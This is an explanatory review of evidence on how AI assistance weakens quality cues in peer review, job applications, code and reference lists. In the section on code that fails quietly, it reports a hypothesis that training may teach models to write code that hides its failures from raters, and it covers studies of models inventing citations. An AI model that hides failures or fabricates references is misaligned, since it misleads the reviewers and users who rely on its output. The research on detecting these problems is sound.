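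So heavily assisted papers still do worse, at least at this journal. But the task force's outcome has the same problem, and there is a more obvious reason to suspect a reaction to style. The task force's members count hard-to-read prose as poor writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treated it as a traditional sign of merit. In a passage quoted in Newport's *Easy is Overrated*, the editors describe papers that look the same as ever on the surface but whose writing "feels weightless". An editor with that reaction may well reject a paper before reading the methods.

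Some venues now deliberately take AI use into account when deciding which papers to accept. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, another machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) because a detector had flagged too much of their text as AI-generated. Acceptance at such a venue therefore can't measure the quality of AI-assisted papers. The reviews are no longer purely human either. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), which covers ICLR 2024 and 2025, found that the use of models in writing reviews had almost doubled in a year.

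*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) is more favorable to assisted authors. It analyses 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. But the articles all come from PubMed, an index of published medical research, so submissions that reviewers rejected are mostly missing. The analysis therefore can't show how well any cue separates good submissions from bad ones.

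### Cover letters

Hiring offers a better test, because an employer eventually finds out how the worker did. Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, which illustrated the theory of signalling earlier, covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers there badly needed a shortcut. They received around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

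Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the written proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job post and understood its goal. The other four were more general, such as correct English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

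The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 from late March 2024. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 in that later period. A score one standard deviation higher was worth about $26 off the bid before ChatGPT and about $15 afterwards. Before ChatGPT, each extra point of score went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the difference was zero, give or take half a percentage point. That estimate is precise enough that the smaller later sample (1,659 hires, against 8,185) doesn't explain the change.

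The preprint study has no equivalent of this last comparison, which uses an outcome measured after the work is done. That outcome isn't fully independent of the hiring decision, because the employer who chose the worker also awards the stars, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The comparison is still much better evidence that a cue has stopped predicting quality than a re-examination of the screeners' own decisions.

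Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still have told a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted anything. General polish had mattered little even before ChatGPT, when Galdin and Silbert could not detect that employers would pay anything for the four general criteria. Similarly, in the field experiments in *Labor market signals*, language models improved cover letters mostly in the standardized sections that carry little weight with recruiters, and applicants did not get more interviews.

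### Falling back on reputation

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge work by its prose may rely more on the author's pedigree and institution. They have no data on whether this is happening in science, but something similar has happened in hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications on Freelancer.com from the months around the launch of its AI writing tool. After the launch, the link between tailoring an application and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by half, and the link between a worker's reputation score and a callback grew 22% stronger. The link between reputation and being hired did not strengthen.

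Employers who had hired on the platform before reduced their reliance on tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who had not. That is mildly encouraging about experienced reviewers, although familiarity with the old applicant pool is only one possible explanation. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and applicants who hadn't used it lost out too, as the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters.

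Reputation was a poor substitute, and newcomers have none. Using data from before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

In science, newcomers and authors who write in a second language have the most to lose if papers are again judged by pedigree. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 89% after they started using a language model, relative to authors who didn't use one. The increase was 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. But more preprints don't necessarily lead to more publications. At *Organization Science*, the chances of publication improved little for teams from non-native-English institutions and newcomers to the field, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026).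 A return to pedigree could explain this, but so could editors' dislike of the prose.

A long list of papers is also easier to produce than it used to be. Researchers who used language models increased their output by 36% on arXiv and 60% on SSRN. An editor who falls back on an author's record would therefore have to look at the papers' content rather than their number.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" might help by checking methods and claims, though they are unsure whether this would keep attention on substance. One early result is not promising. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Baumann and colleagues had 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 rewritten automatically, with mostly stylistic changes and no new experiments, and AI reviewers then gave them higher scores.

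## How defects in AI-written code differ from human ones

The studies of preprints had to measure quality by reviewers' own verdicts. With code, researchers can also run the program and see what it does, or use software to search it for known kinds of mistakes, which is called static analysis. A tool such as Pylint reads Python code without running it and prints a warning wherever one of its rules matches, for example at an unused variable. Most large comparisons of human and machine code count such warnings, though a warning is not always a bug.

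### The same functions, written twice

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 human-written functions from GitHub, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java, with versions written by three models: GPT-3.5 (the April 2023 version of ChatGPT), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models worked from each function's docstring, a short description of what the function does. All four versions of a function are meant to do the same thing, so the differences between them can't come from people and models working on different tasks.

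Each analysis tool has its own list of rules, so the researchers classified the warnings using two standard schemes. Orthogonal Defect Classification groups defects by type, such as a wrongly assigned value, a flawed algorithm or a bad interface between parts of a program. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of the mistakes behind vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit.

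The machine-written functions were shorter and more repetitive. Human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, compared with 4.5 to 6.9 for the models' functions, and had about twice as many branches (points where the program chooses between paths). The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning and the most common warning of each kind.

| | Functions with a defect warning | Most common defect | Functions with a security warning | Most common weakness |
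|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, human | 55% | Use of a class's internal parts | 5.6% | No proper check for unusual conditions |
| Python, GPT-3.5 | 39% | Unused argument | 8.0% | Command injection |
| Python, DeepSeek | 61% | Unused argument | 8.0% | Command injection |
| Python, Qwen | 62% | Unused argument | 5.7% | No proper check for unusual conditions |
| Java, human | 34% | Too many branches | 3.0% | Sensitive data in logs |
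| Java, GPT-3.5 | 35% | Leftover print statements | 8.2% | Sensitive data in logs |
| Java, DeepSeek | 70% | Field that should be constant | 19.6% | Sensitive data in logs |
| Java, Qwen | 27% | Unused argument | 6.1% | Sensitive data in logs |

GPT-3.5 wrote cleaner Python than people did, and Qwen wrote cleaner Java. The kinds of defect differed more clearly. Warnings in human Java code were mostly about algorithms, especially overly complicated functions. Nearly half the warnings in human Python code came from a single rule against accessing parts of a class marked as internal. Programmers often do this on purpose, so the count overstates the defects in human code.

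The models' most common Python fault was an argument that the function accepts but never uses. A reviewer who sees an argument called `timeout` assumes that the function will stop waiting after the given time, even if the function ignores it. Good naming used to be some evidence of good code, as Butler and colleagues found, but here the name describes something the function doesn't do. GPT-3.5 also gave its functions longer names than people did (17.6 characters against 14.2 in Python), yet more of its functions had security warnings. Static analysis catches an ignored argument immediately, and so does running the function twice with very different values and seeing no change.

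The way the models were prompted probably explains part of this difference. DeepSeek and Qwen were given the first line of each function, which listed its arguments, but none of the surrounding project. DeepSeek left about 112,000 arguments unused and Qwen about 213,000. GPT-3.5 was given only the description and left about 33,000 unused, not far above the 27,000 in the human-written code. A model given the whole project might leave fewer unused, since the surrounding code can show what an argument is for.

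### Short code and familiar code

A year later, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 functions in C, the language of much operating-system code, bringing the total to 787,562. The machine versions were again roughly half as long as the human ones.

Short, simple functions are easier to read, and reviewers prefer them and tools score them higher. The Maintainability Index, a popular score, combines a function's length, branching and symbol density. Python functions written by people averaged 61 and those written by the models averaged 68, with similar gaps in Java and C. But the formula gives shorter functions better scores regardless of what they leave out. Improta and colleagues therefore warn that dashboards calibrated on human code may overvalue compactness. They suspect that the missing lines are mostly error handling, input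 checks and code for unusual cases.

This is unconfirmed, because nobody ran the functions. A short description also leaves out much that the original programmer knew, so nobody may have asked for some of the missing code. A reviewer can settle the question for a single function by running it on empty, malformed and extremely large inputs.

The researchers also tested whether complexity predicts warnings within each author's code, which is close to measuring cue validity. Longer functions had more defect warnings for every author in every language, with correlations as high as 0.55. Once the researchers controlled for length, complexity added little. No measure of structure or style had a correlation with security warnings above 0.21 in either direction. In both human and AI code, it still makes sense to read long functions more carefully, since they contain more code that can be wrong, but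 a short function is not much safer from attack.

Familiarity was a less reliable cue. To measure it, the researchers replaced all names with placeholders and calculated how easily a simple statistical model could predict each next symbol. Among human-written functions, the more predictable ones had very slightly fewer defect warnings. In Python code by DeepSeek and Qwen, the most predictable functions had somewhat more (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14). Gonçalves and colleagues observed that experienced reviewers spend little effort on code that follows an established pattern. With these two models, that habit would direct reviewers slightly away from the functions with more warnings. However, the effect is weak, comes largely from minor faults such as unused arguments and near-empty classes, and did not appear in code by GPT-3.5.

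AI-written functions may no longer be shorter than human ones, so distrusting unusually short functions, a cue that dates from 2023, may no longer help reviewers. Improta and colleagues gave 600 of their tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Its code had 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human code.

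### Different vulnerabilities

The older models did most clearly worse than humans on security. GPT-3.5's Python code had roughly 20 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with about 7 for human code, based on the totals and average lengths that Cotroneo and colleagues report. Much of the difference was command injection, in which text from a user can run as an operating system command. The scanner flagged it 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 times in human code. In Java, 62% of DeepSeek's security warnings concerned sensitive data in logs or debugging code that should not reach users.

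An ordinary line of working code can carry a risk of command injection. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an open-source project, where GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a call to stop a system service. The command was correct and worked, but the call included the setting `shell=True`, which passes the command to the system as text. An attacker who could change that text could add other commands to it. In this case the text was fixed, so nobody could exploit it yet, and a later commit removed the setting.

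Such a line is tidy and passes any normal test, so the usual signs of quality don't expose the flaw. Static analysis finds it by looking for the setting. A test can also find it if the input is hostile, such as a file name with a second command attached. Vulnerability counts are hard to interpret because a scanner gives a similar warning whether an attacker can reach the line today or only after some future change.

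The results in C went the other way. The human code had 13,565 high-severity warnings, while each model's code had between 5,941 and 11,491. Most of the human ones were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. The models produced fewer of those but more race conditions, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Part of Qwen's advantage is an artefact, because 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed and the scanner can't find vulnerabilities in code it can't parse. Even so, the C results rule out the simple claim that AI-written code is less secure than human code. A reviewer who looks only for the classic memory errors will also miss more in a model's C code than in a person's. Race conditions are hard to trigger in a test, so static analysis is the more practical check.

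Claude Opus 4.8 no longer wrote the short functions and boilerplate seen in the older models' code, but its code still had some of the same security problems. It triggered security warnings on 30.2% of the 600 tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C, and small enough in Java that it could be due to chance. Command injection again stood out in Python, with 26 warnings for Claude's code and 8 for the human code. The researchers had picked these tasks because at least two of the older models triggered several warnings on them, so the comparison is biased against Claude if it shares those models' weaknesses.

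### How often 2026 models write vulnerable code

Published vulnerability rates for AI-written code range from about one file in eight to more than two thirds of programs, mostly because the studies measure different things. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, but the studies used so many different datasets and measures that their results are hard to combine.

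The low figure comes from code that people had chosen to publish. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 92% of cases. The scanner CodeQL found no listed weakness in 87.9% of the 7,703 files they analysed. Python files had the highest rate of weaknesses, at 16% to 18.5%. The rule set also checked for reliability and maintainability, so some of the weaknesses may have little to do with security.

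Tests produce higher figures. *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), from the security company Veracode, reported that models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, across 80 curated tasks and more than 100 models. Veracode sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the results. The next year was almost the same, with 56% of programs passing on average. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best of 11 new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that models prevented cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, only 15% of the time.

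Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that more than 95% of the programs had correct syntax, but only about 55% were secure. Suppose that of 100 programs, 95 have correct syntax and 55 are secure. Even if all 5 with broken syntax are insecure, 40 of the 45 insecure programs still have correct syntax. Correct syntax is then at most about 1.1 times as likely in secure programs as in insecure ones, so it is almost useless as a cue that code is secure.

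A smaller independent test found similar rates for four of Anthropic's Claude models. For *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had each model attempt 26 Python tasks 20 times each, with every task built around one of nine well-known weaknesses. Two scanners found nothing wrong with 54.4% of the first drafts by Claude Opus 4.8, 46.9% by Sonnet 4.6, 34.8% by Sonnet 5 and 30.6% by Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, so a reviewer can't assume a newer model writes safer code.

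These tasks deliberately create chances to write vulnerable code, and ordinary programming has fewer of them. The test rates measure how often a model avoids a known danger, but they are weak evidence of how much everyday code is vulnerable. None of these measurements cover models released after August 2026.

Surikov also had the models repair their drafts. With comments from a second model and background on each weakness, they reduced the number of warnings by 42%. When they also received the scanners' warnings, they reduced it by 57%. Surikov used the same scanners to evaluate the repairs, however, so in the second case the models had already received some of the information used to test them. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of warning. Reviewers therefore need to scan all the code again after a repair, because fixing one line may introduce a defect in another.

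### Failing quietly

Some code has no obvious weakness and passes its tests, but gives no sign when it fails. The following invented function is meant to check whether a website should refuse a login.

```python
def is_suspended(user_id):
    """Return True if the account is suspended."""
    try:
        return accounts.get(user_id).suspended
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The `try` block looks the user up in a database. If anything goes wrong, Python jumps to the `except` block and the function returns `False`.

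A reviewer sees a clear name, a description that matches the code, and error handling. Error handling used to suggest a careful author, and this version looks more carefully written than one without it. The two obvious tests pass, since the code returns `True` for a suspended user and `False` for any other user.

When the database goes down, every lookup fails and the function returns `False`, so a suspended user can log in wherever the rest of the site still works. The program doesn't crash and nothing appears in the logs. The calling code gets the same `False` whether the account is fine or the lookup failed. Without the `try` block, the login page would have shown an error and someone would have fixed the database.

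To expose the problem, a test has to cause the failure deliberately:

```python
def test_database_failure(monkeypatch):
    def broken_get(user_id):
        raise ConnectionError("database down")
    monkeypatch.setattr(accounts, "get", broken_get)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        is_suspended(42)
```

The test replaces the real lookup with one that always fails, and checks that the error reaches the caller. The function above fails this test because it returns `False` instead. Two easier checks also flag the same part of the function. Pylint warns about any `except Exception`, and a coverage report, which lists the lines that ran during testing, would show that the two obvious tests never ran the last line.

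Neither of the easier checks can show whether the default value does harm. Returning a default on failure would be fine if the function fetched a profile picture and the default was a grey silhouette. Someone has to know how the rest of the program uses the default.

Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI systems are more likely than people to write code that hides failures. Parris suggests that people who rate a model's code during training mark down a program that crashes, but may not notice one that carries on with a wrong result. Training would then teach the model to hide failures. This explanation fits the general pattern of visible faults disappearing first, but Parris did not test it, and leaves the necessary comparison of models before and after such training to future work.

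To test whether the pattern is more common in AI-written code, Parris built a scanner with 15 checks for hidden failure, 13 of them automatic. He ran it on 955 files credited to AI agents and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner found 0.435 serious warnings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The clearest difference was in exception handling, with 263 warnings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The two groups were about equal on several other checks, and human code did worse on unsupervised background tasks.

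This is moderate evidence at best. It comes from one author, who used a scanner he designed and reports no hand-checked false-alarm rate for it. The AI and human files did not implement the same programs, so the AI agents may have worked on tasks that need more error handling. An earlier pilot with 300 AI files and 300 human files found no difference in Python, while the larger study found that the AI rate in Python was more than double the human rate.

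The paired functions do not support the claim either. Catching every kind of error was one of the five most common defects in human Java code but not in any model's. In Python, inadequate checks for unusual conditions produced 13,157 warnings in human code and 1,539 in GPT-3.5's. Very short functions may have too little error handling to show such defects, whereas the agents' files came from real projects. Quiet failure is a real pattern and reviewers should test for it, but it is still uncertain whether models produce more of it than people do.

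Parris also asked another language model to audit three files from one project. The model agreed with none of the scanner's 7 findings in the first file, none of its 8 in the second, and 5 of its 7 in the third. Nobody established whether the model or the scanner was right, but their disagreement is a reason not to accept a second model's approval in place of a test that triggers the failure.

### How long the defects last

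Liu and colleagues followed AI-written code after it entered real projects. They collected 302,579 commits (saved changes to a project) that listed one of five AI assistants as author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to find the issues it introduced, then checked whether those issues remained in the latest version of the project.

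About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, most often an `except` block that catches every error. One such block, which Claude wrote in ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, silently ignored any failure to load a data file. The project fixed it within hours, in a commit that mentions review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an automated reviewer.

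Security issues made up 4.7% of the total, with 22,687 found in 5,142 commits, or about 1.7% of all commits studied. The largest group involved file paths that an attacker might use to reach files elsewhere on the system. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

Of all the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. They give no separate figure for security issues, so 22.7% is not the survival rate of AI-written vulnerabilities. Some security issues do last. For example, in December 2024 the AI coding agent Devin added a request to a search service without setting a time limit, and that request was still there when the researchers looked.

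Some of the other 77.3% may have disappeared without anyone noticing them, because an issue also counts as gone if a programmer deleted the file or rewrote it for another reason. The search covered every branch of each project, including drafts that may never have reached the main version, and issues in abandoned drafts would also count as gone. Age made little clear difference, with 22.8% of issues more than nine months old surviving, compared with 21.3% of those under three months old.

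The researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged 14% to be false alarms. The study has no comparison group of human-written code, because programmers often use AI without recording it. Earlier research found that code smells in human code can also last a long time, so these figures don't show that AI-written defects last longer than human ones.

The most common correctness issue, with 23,856 instances, was a name that the code uses but never defines. In firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote a call that passed a list of settings, each in the form `max_urls=max_urls`. One line read `cache=cache`, but nothing called `cache` existed. The line looked just like the correct ones around it, so a reviewer looking only at the changed lines would have had no reason to question it. The bug lasted 42 days. Static analysis flags it immediately, and running the function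 once would also have revealed it, because Python stops with an error when it reaches that line.

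## Invented references that passed peer review

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, or whose details belong to no real work. Like the undefined name in firecrawl's code, it looks the same as the correct entries around it, but anyone who looks it up will find the problem. Referees used to learn something from a reference list without looking up its entries, because compiling a long one took effort. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, describes extensive referencing as mostly a way of signaling, through that effort, that the author had studied the literature. A language model can now write an equally long list in seconds, with invented works among the real ones.

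### The NeurIPS audit

The best-known audit comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes a scan of 4,841 of the conference's accepted papers. The software searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and staff manually checked those it flagged. The company published a table of 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

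In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were completely invented, and 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as a real title with the wrong authors. Four had a real identifier, such as an arXiv number, that belonged to a different work. Two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

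One person did all the coding, in three days, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. The 4% figure for misused identifiers counts only primary codes. Including the secondary codes adds another 29 cases and brings the total to a third of the citations. Because Ansari gave every citation both a primary and a secondary code, every citation had to show several kinds of deception, which is the paper's most striking claim.

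Ansari also suggests that a model had picked up one invented reference from a preprint in its training data. But the preprint looks like an earlier draft of the NeurIPS paper that repeats the reference, since both use the name NFL-BA and share most of the wording of their titles. The authors may have carried the reference over from the draft.

GPTZero has an interest in finding fabricated citations, and The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the company used the analysis to promote its new citation checker. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the company puts the checker's accuracy above 99% and that another conference, ICLR, has hired it to check submissions. The published table is better evidence than the accuracy claim because anyone can look up the entries. A few of them could be human slips. One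 combines the title of a real paper on recommending products with the authors, date and venue of another real paper, which could happen if someone pasted a new title over an old entry.

### A link that opens the wrong paper

One of the NeurIPS papers cites a paper that does not exist, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". The reference lists five authors, including the well-known AI researchers Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, and gives an arXiv number and the year 2021.

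A reviewer in the field may recognize the names in an invented reference, and the title sounds right. The arXiv number has the correct form, and its first four digits, which give the year and month, match the date in the citation. The number links to a real arXiv paper, and many people would close the page at this point, more confident than before. But the working link shows only that the number belongs to some paper. They would have to compare the title and authors on the page with those in the citation to see that the paper is a different one.

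*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives a similar example from a language technology conference. The reference lists three authors and a real journal for an article about AI in language learning, but the link opens a paper about Canine, a language model that reads text character by character.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 reviewers whether they had ever followed a DOI link (a permanent link to a publication) to check that a cited paper existed. Only two said they did so frequently, while 13 said occasionally and 15 said rarely or never.

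### How many papers are affected

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, the main conference in language technology, and its sister conferences NAACL and EMNLP. They extracted about 742,000 references, kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and compared the titles with several databases. They scored each pair of titles as follows:

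similarity = 1 − (characters to change / length of the longer title)

A reference became a candidate if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. An 80-character title could therefore contain up to eight wrong characters and still match. The researchers then searched by hand for the candidates in each of the 2,950 flagged papers, moving on to the next paper once they confirmed a fabrication.

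The researchers confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, only 10% of those flagged. Most of the false alarms came from misread PDFs and imperfect title matching. About 5% of papers with a single suspect reference had a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

People also make citation errors, so these counts need a human baseline. Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking the 2,530 references it flagged, and found 739 invalid ones in 604 papers. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier rate reflects ordinary error, such error would account for a little over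 half of the affected papers in 2025.

Some of the older errors came from websites. Sixteen papers cite the 2020 paper AugMix under the same wrong title, which came from the "cite" button on a conference website. Other errors have no such explanation. A 2022 security paper cites a talk at a 2021 conference, but the conference's full proceedings contain nothing with that title.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Even before ChatGPT, a small and steady share of titles matched nothing, because the software misread them or the databases did not include them. Zhao and colleagues treated this share as the baseline and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21%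 on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that these collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025.

The method can't identify which references are fabricated, and other changes in what authors cite could contribute to the excess. Still, the rate tended to be higher in arXiv fields where abstracts show more signs of language model use (correlation of 0.44).

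An audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* confirmed 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to a summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest rate for conferences, with about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 containing two or more likely fabrications.

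| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5% with at least two |
| The *Lancet* audit | Biomedical articles | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

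The audits use different definitions, so the rows are not directly comparable. For example, Xu and colleagues compared only titles, while Russinovich and colleagues also counted real titles with substantially wrong author lists. The *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum, because that audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabrication had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, including PubMed Central, which is about nine times the *Lancet* rate for 2025.

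A journal's prestige doesn't help much in deciding which papers to check. Fabricated references were rarer in the top tenth of biomedical journals and more common in the bottom tenth, but Zhao and colleagues found no consistent trend in between.

### Whether anyone read the list

Some fabricated citations closely resemble real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes one with a real title and the correct venue. It listed only prominent researchers in the field, none of whom had written the paper. According to Zhao and colleagues, real people named as authors on fabricated citations have published 69% more papers on average than authors on comparable real citations. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that most of the fabricated entries in the *Lancet* audit were also convincing,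 correctly formatted and on topic. A referee who skims a reference list for familiar names and suitable titles would find both in entries like these.

Even a quick reading would show that other entries are fake. GPTZero's table includes two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", one with a note that the URL is "to be updated". Three entries have arXiv numbers ending in XXXX, and two are credited to John Doe and Jane Smith or to John Smith and Jane Doe. That makes at least seven such entries, though Ansari coded only two as placeholders. They come from four papers, which between 12 and 20 reviewers must have read.

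Entries like these would almost never be published if reviewers read reference lists and were fooled only by convincing fabrications. None of these audits tested this directly by following obvious and convincing fabrications from submission to publication and comparing how many of each survived, but reviewers' own accounts also suggest that many do not read reference lists closely. Of the 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed, 7 said they checked the references carefully, 18 skimmed them and 5 did not check them. When asked what they looked for, 28 named missing related work and only 10 named whether the cited papers exist. Twenty-four had never suspected a fabricated reference. The sample is small, and the reviewers who volunteered may well be more careful than average.

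This neglect also predates language models. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, and most of those errors did not involve AI. Journals still remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the fabrications remained.

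The program chairs of ACL 2026 say that reviewers identified many non-existent references, and the organizers rejected the submissions that contained them. A later automated check, confirmed by humans, found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers that the conference had accepted.

Sakai and colleagues looked for signs of the same filtering in earlier years. The software flagged 30.3% of the anonymous submissions that authors had posted publicly from the round leading to ACL 2025, compared with 17.7% of the papers that ACL accepted. This is weak evidence, because most flags are false alarms and fewer than a fifth of authors had posted their submissions. The difference was even larger for EMNLP 2024 (29.4% against 15.0%), when fabrications were still rare, so much of it probably has another cause, perhaps that weaker papers have messier reference lists.

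Authors can also add references after review, so reviewers may never have seen some of the published fabrications. But GPTZero found more than 50 fabricated references in papers still under review for ICLR 2026, and Ansari notes that some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

The evidence suggests that fabricated citations get through mainly because reviewers don't read the reference list. The citations' resemblance to real ones probably matters more for reviewers who skim the list and for authors who accept a model's suggestions. Teaching reviewers to recognize suspicious entries would therefore achieve little unless they also started reading the list.

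### Court filings

In court, the other side has a reason to look up every citation. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge. He sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyers under an existing rule that makes lawyers answerable for the filings they sign.

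Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. They expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, because science has better indexes. This is doubtful for citations of case law, since lawyers have extensive databases of decisions and their opponents have a motive to search them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving invented material, but it includes only cases that courts noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain fabrications or how many go undetected.

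### Whether a fabricated citation matters

The NeurIPS board said in a statement quoted by Goldman that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. A fabricated reference may result, for example, from an author giving a model a partial description of a real paper and asking it to format the reference. A colleague of Spinellis called hallucinated references "very much typos". Ansari objects that readers can still find the source despite a typo, whereas a fabricated citation is a claim to support that does not exist.

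The damage an invented reference does depends on what it is cited for. Removing one of six examples of related work doesn't affect the argument, but if the paper relies on the invented reference for a step in its argument, that step is unsupported.

A fabricated citation could also be a useful new cue, since it shows that the author left at least one thing unchecked. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts arXiv's moderators rejected had about 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted, which suggests that manuscripts with fabricated citations tend to have other problems too. But moderators do not test whether results are correct, and none of these audits checked the results of the affected papers, so it is still unknown how well a fabricated citation predicts a wrong result.

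Whether a cited paper exists is also the easiest thing to check about a citation. A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for, and Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common and harder to detect than invented references. It also arises in AI-written proofs.

### How well automatic lookup works

Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated citations, so spot checks usually miss them. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. Software can check every reference, at a cost of about $0.04 per paper in one scan by Russinovich and colleagues.

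The difficulty is false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and judged 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Tool | Problematic references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
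| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

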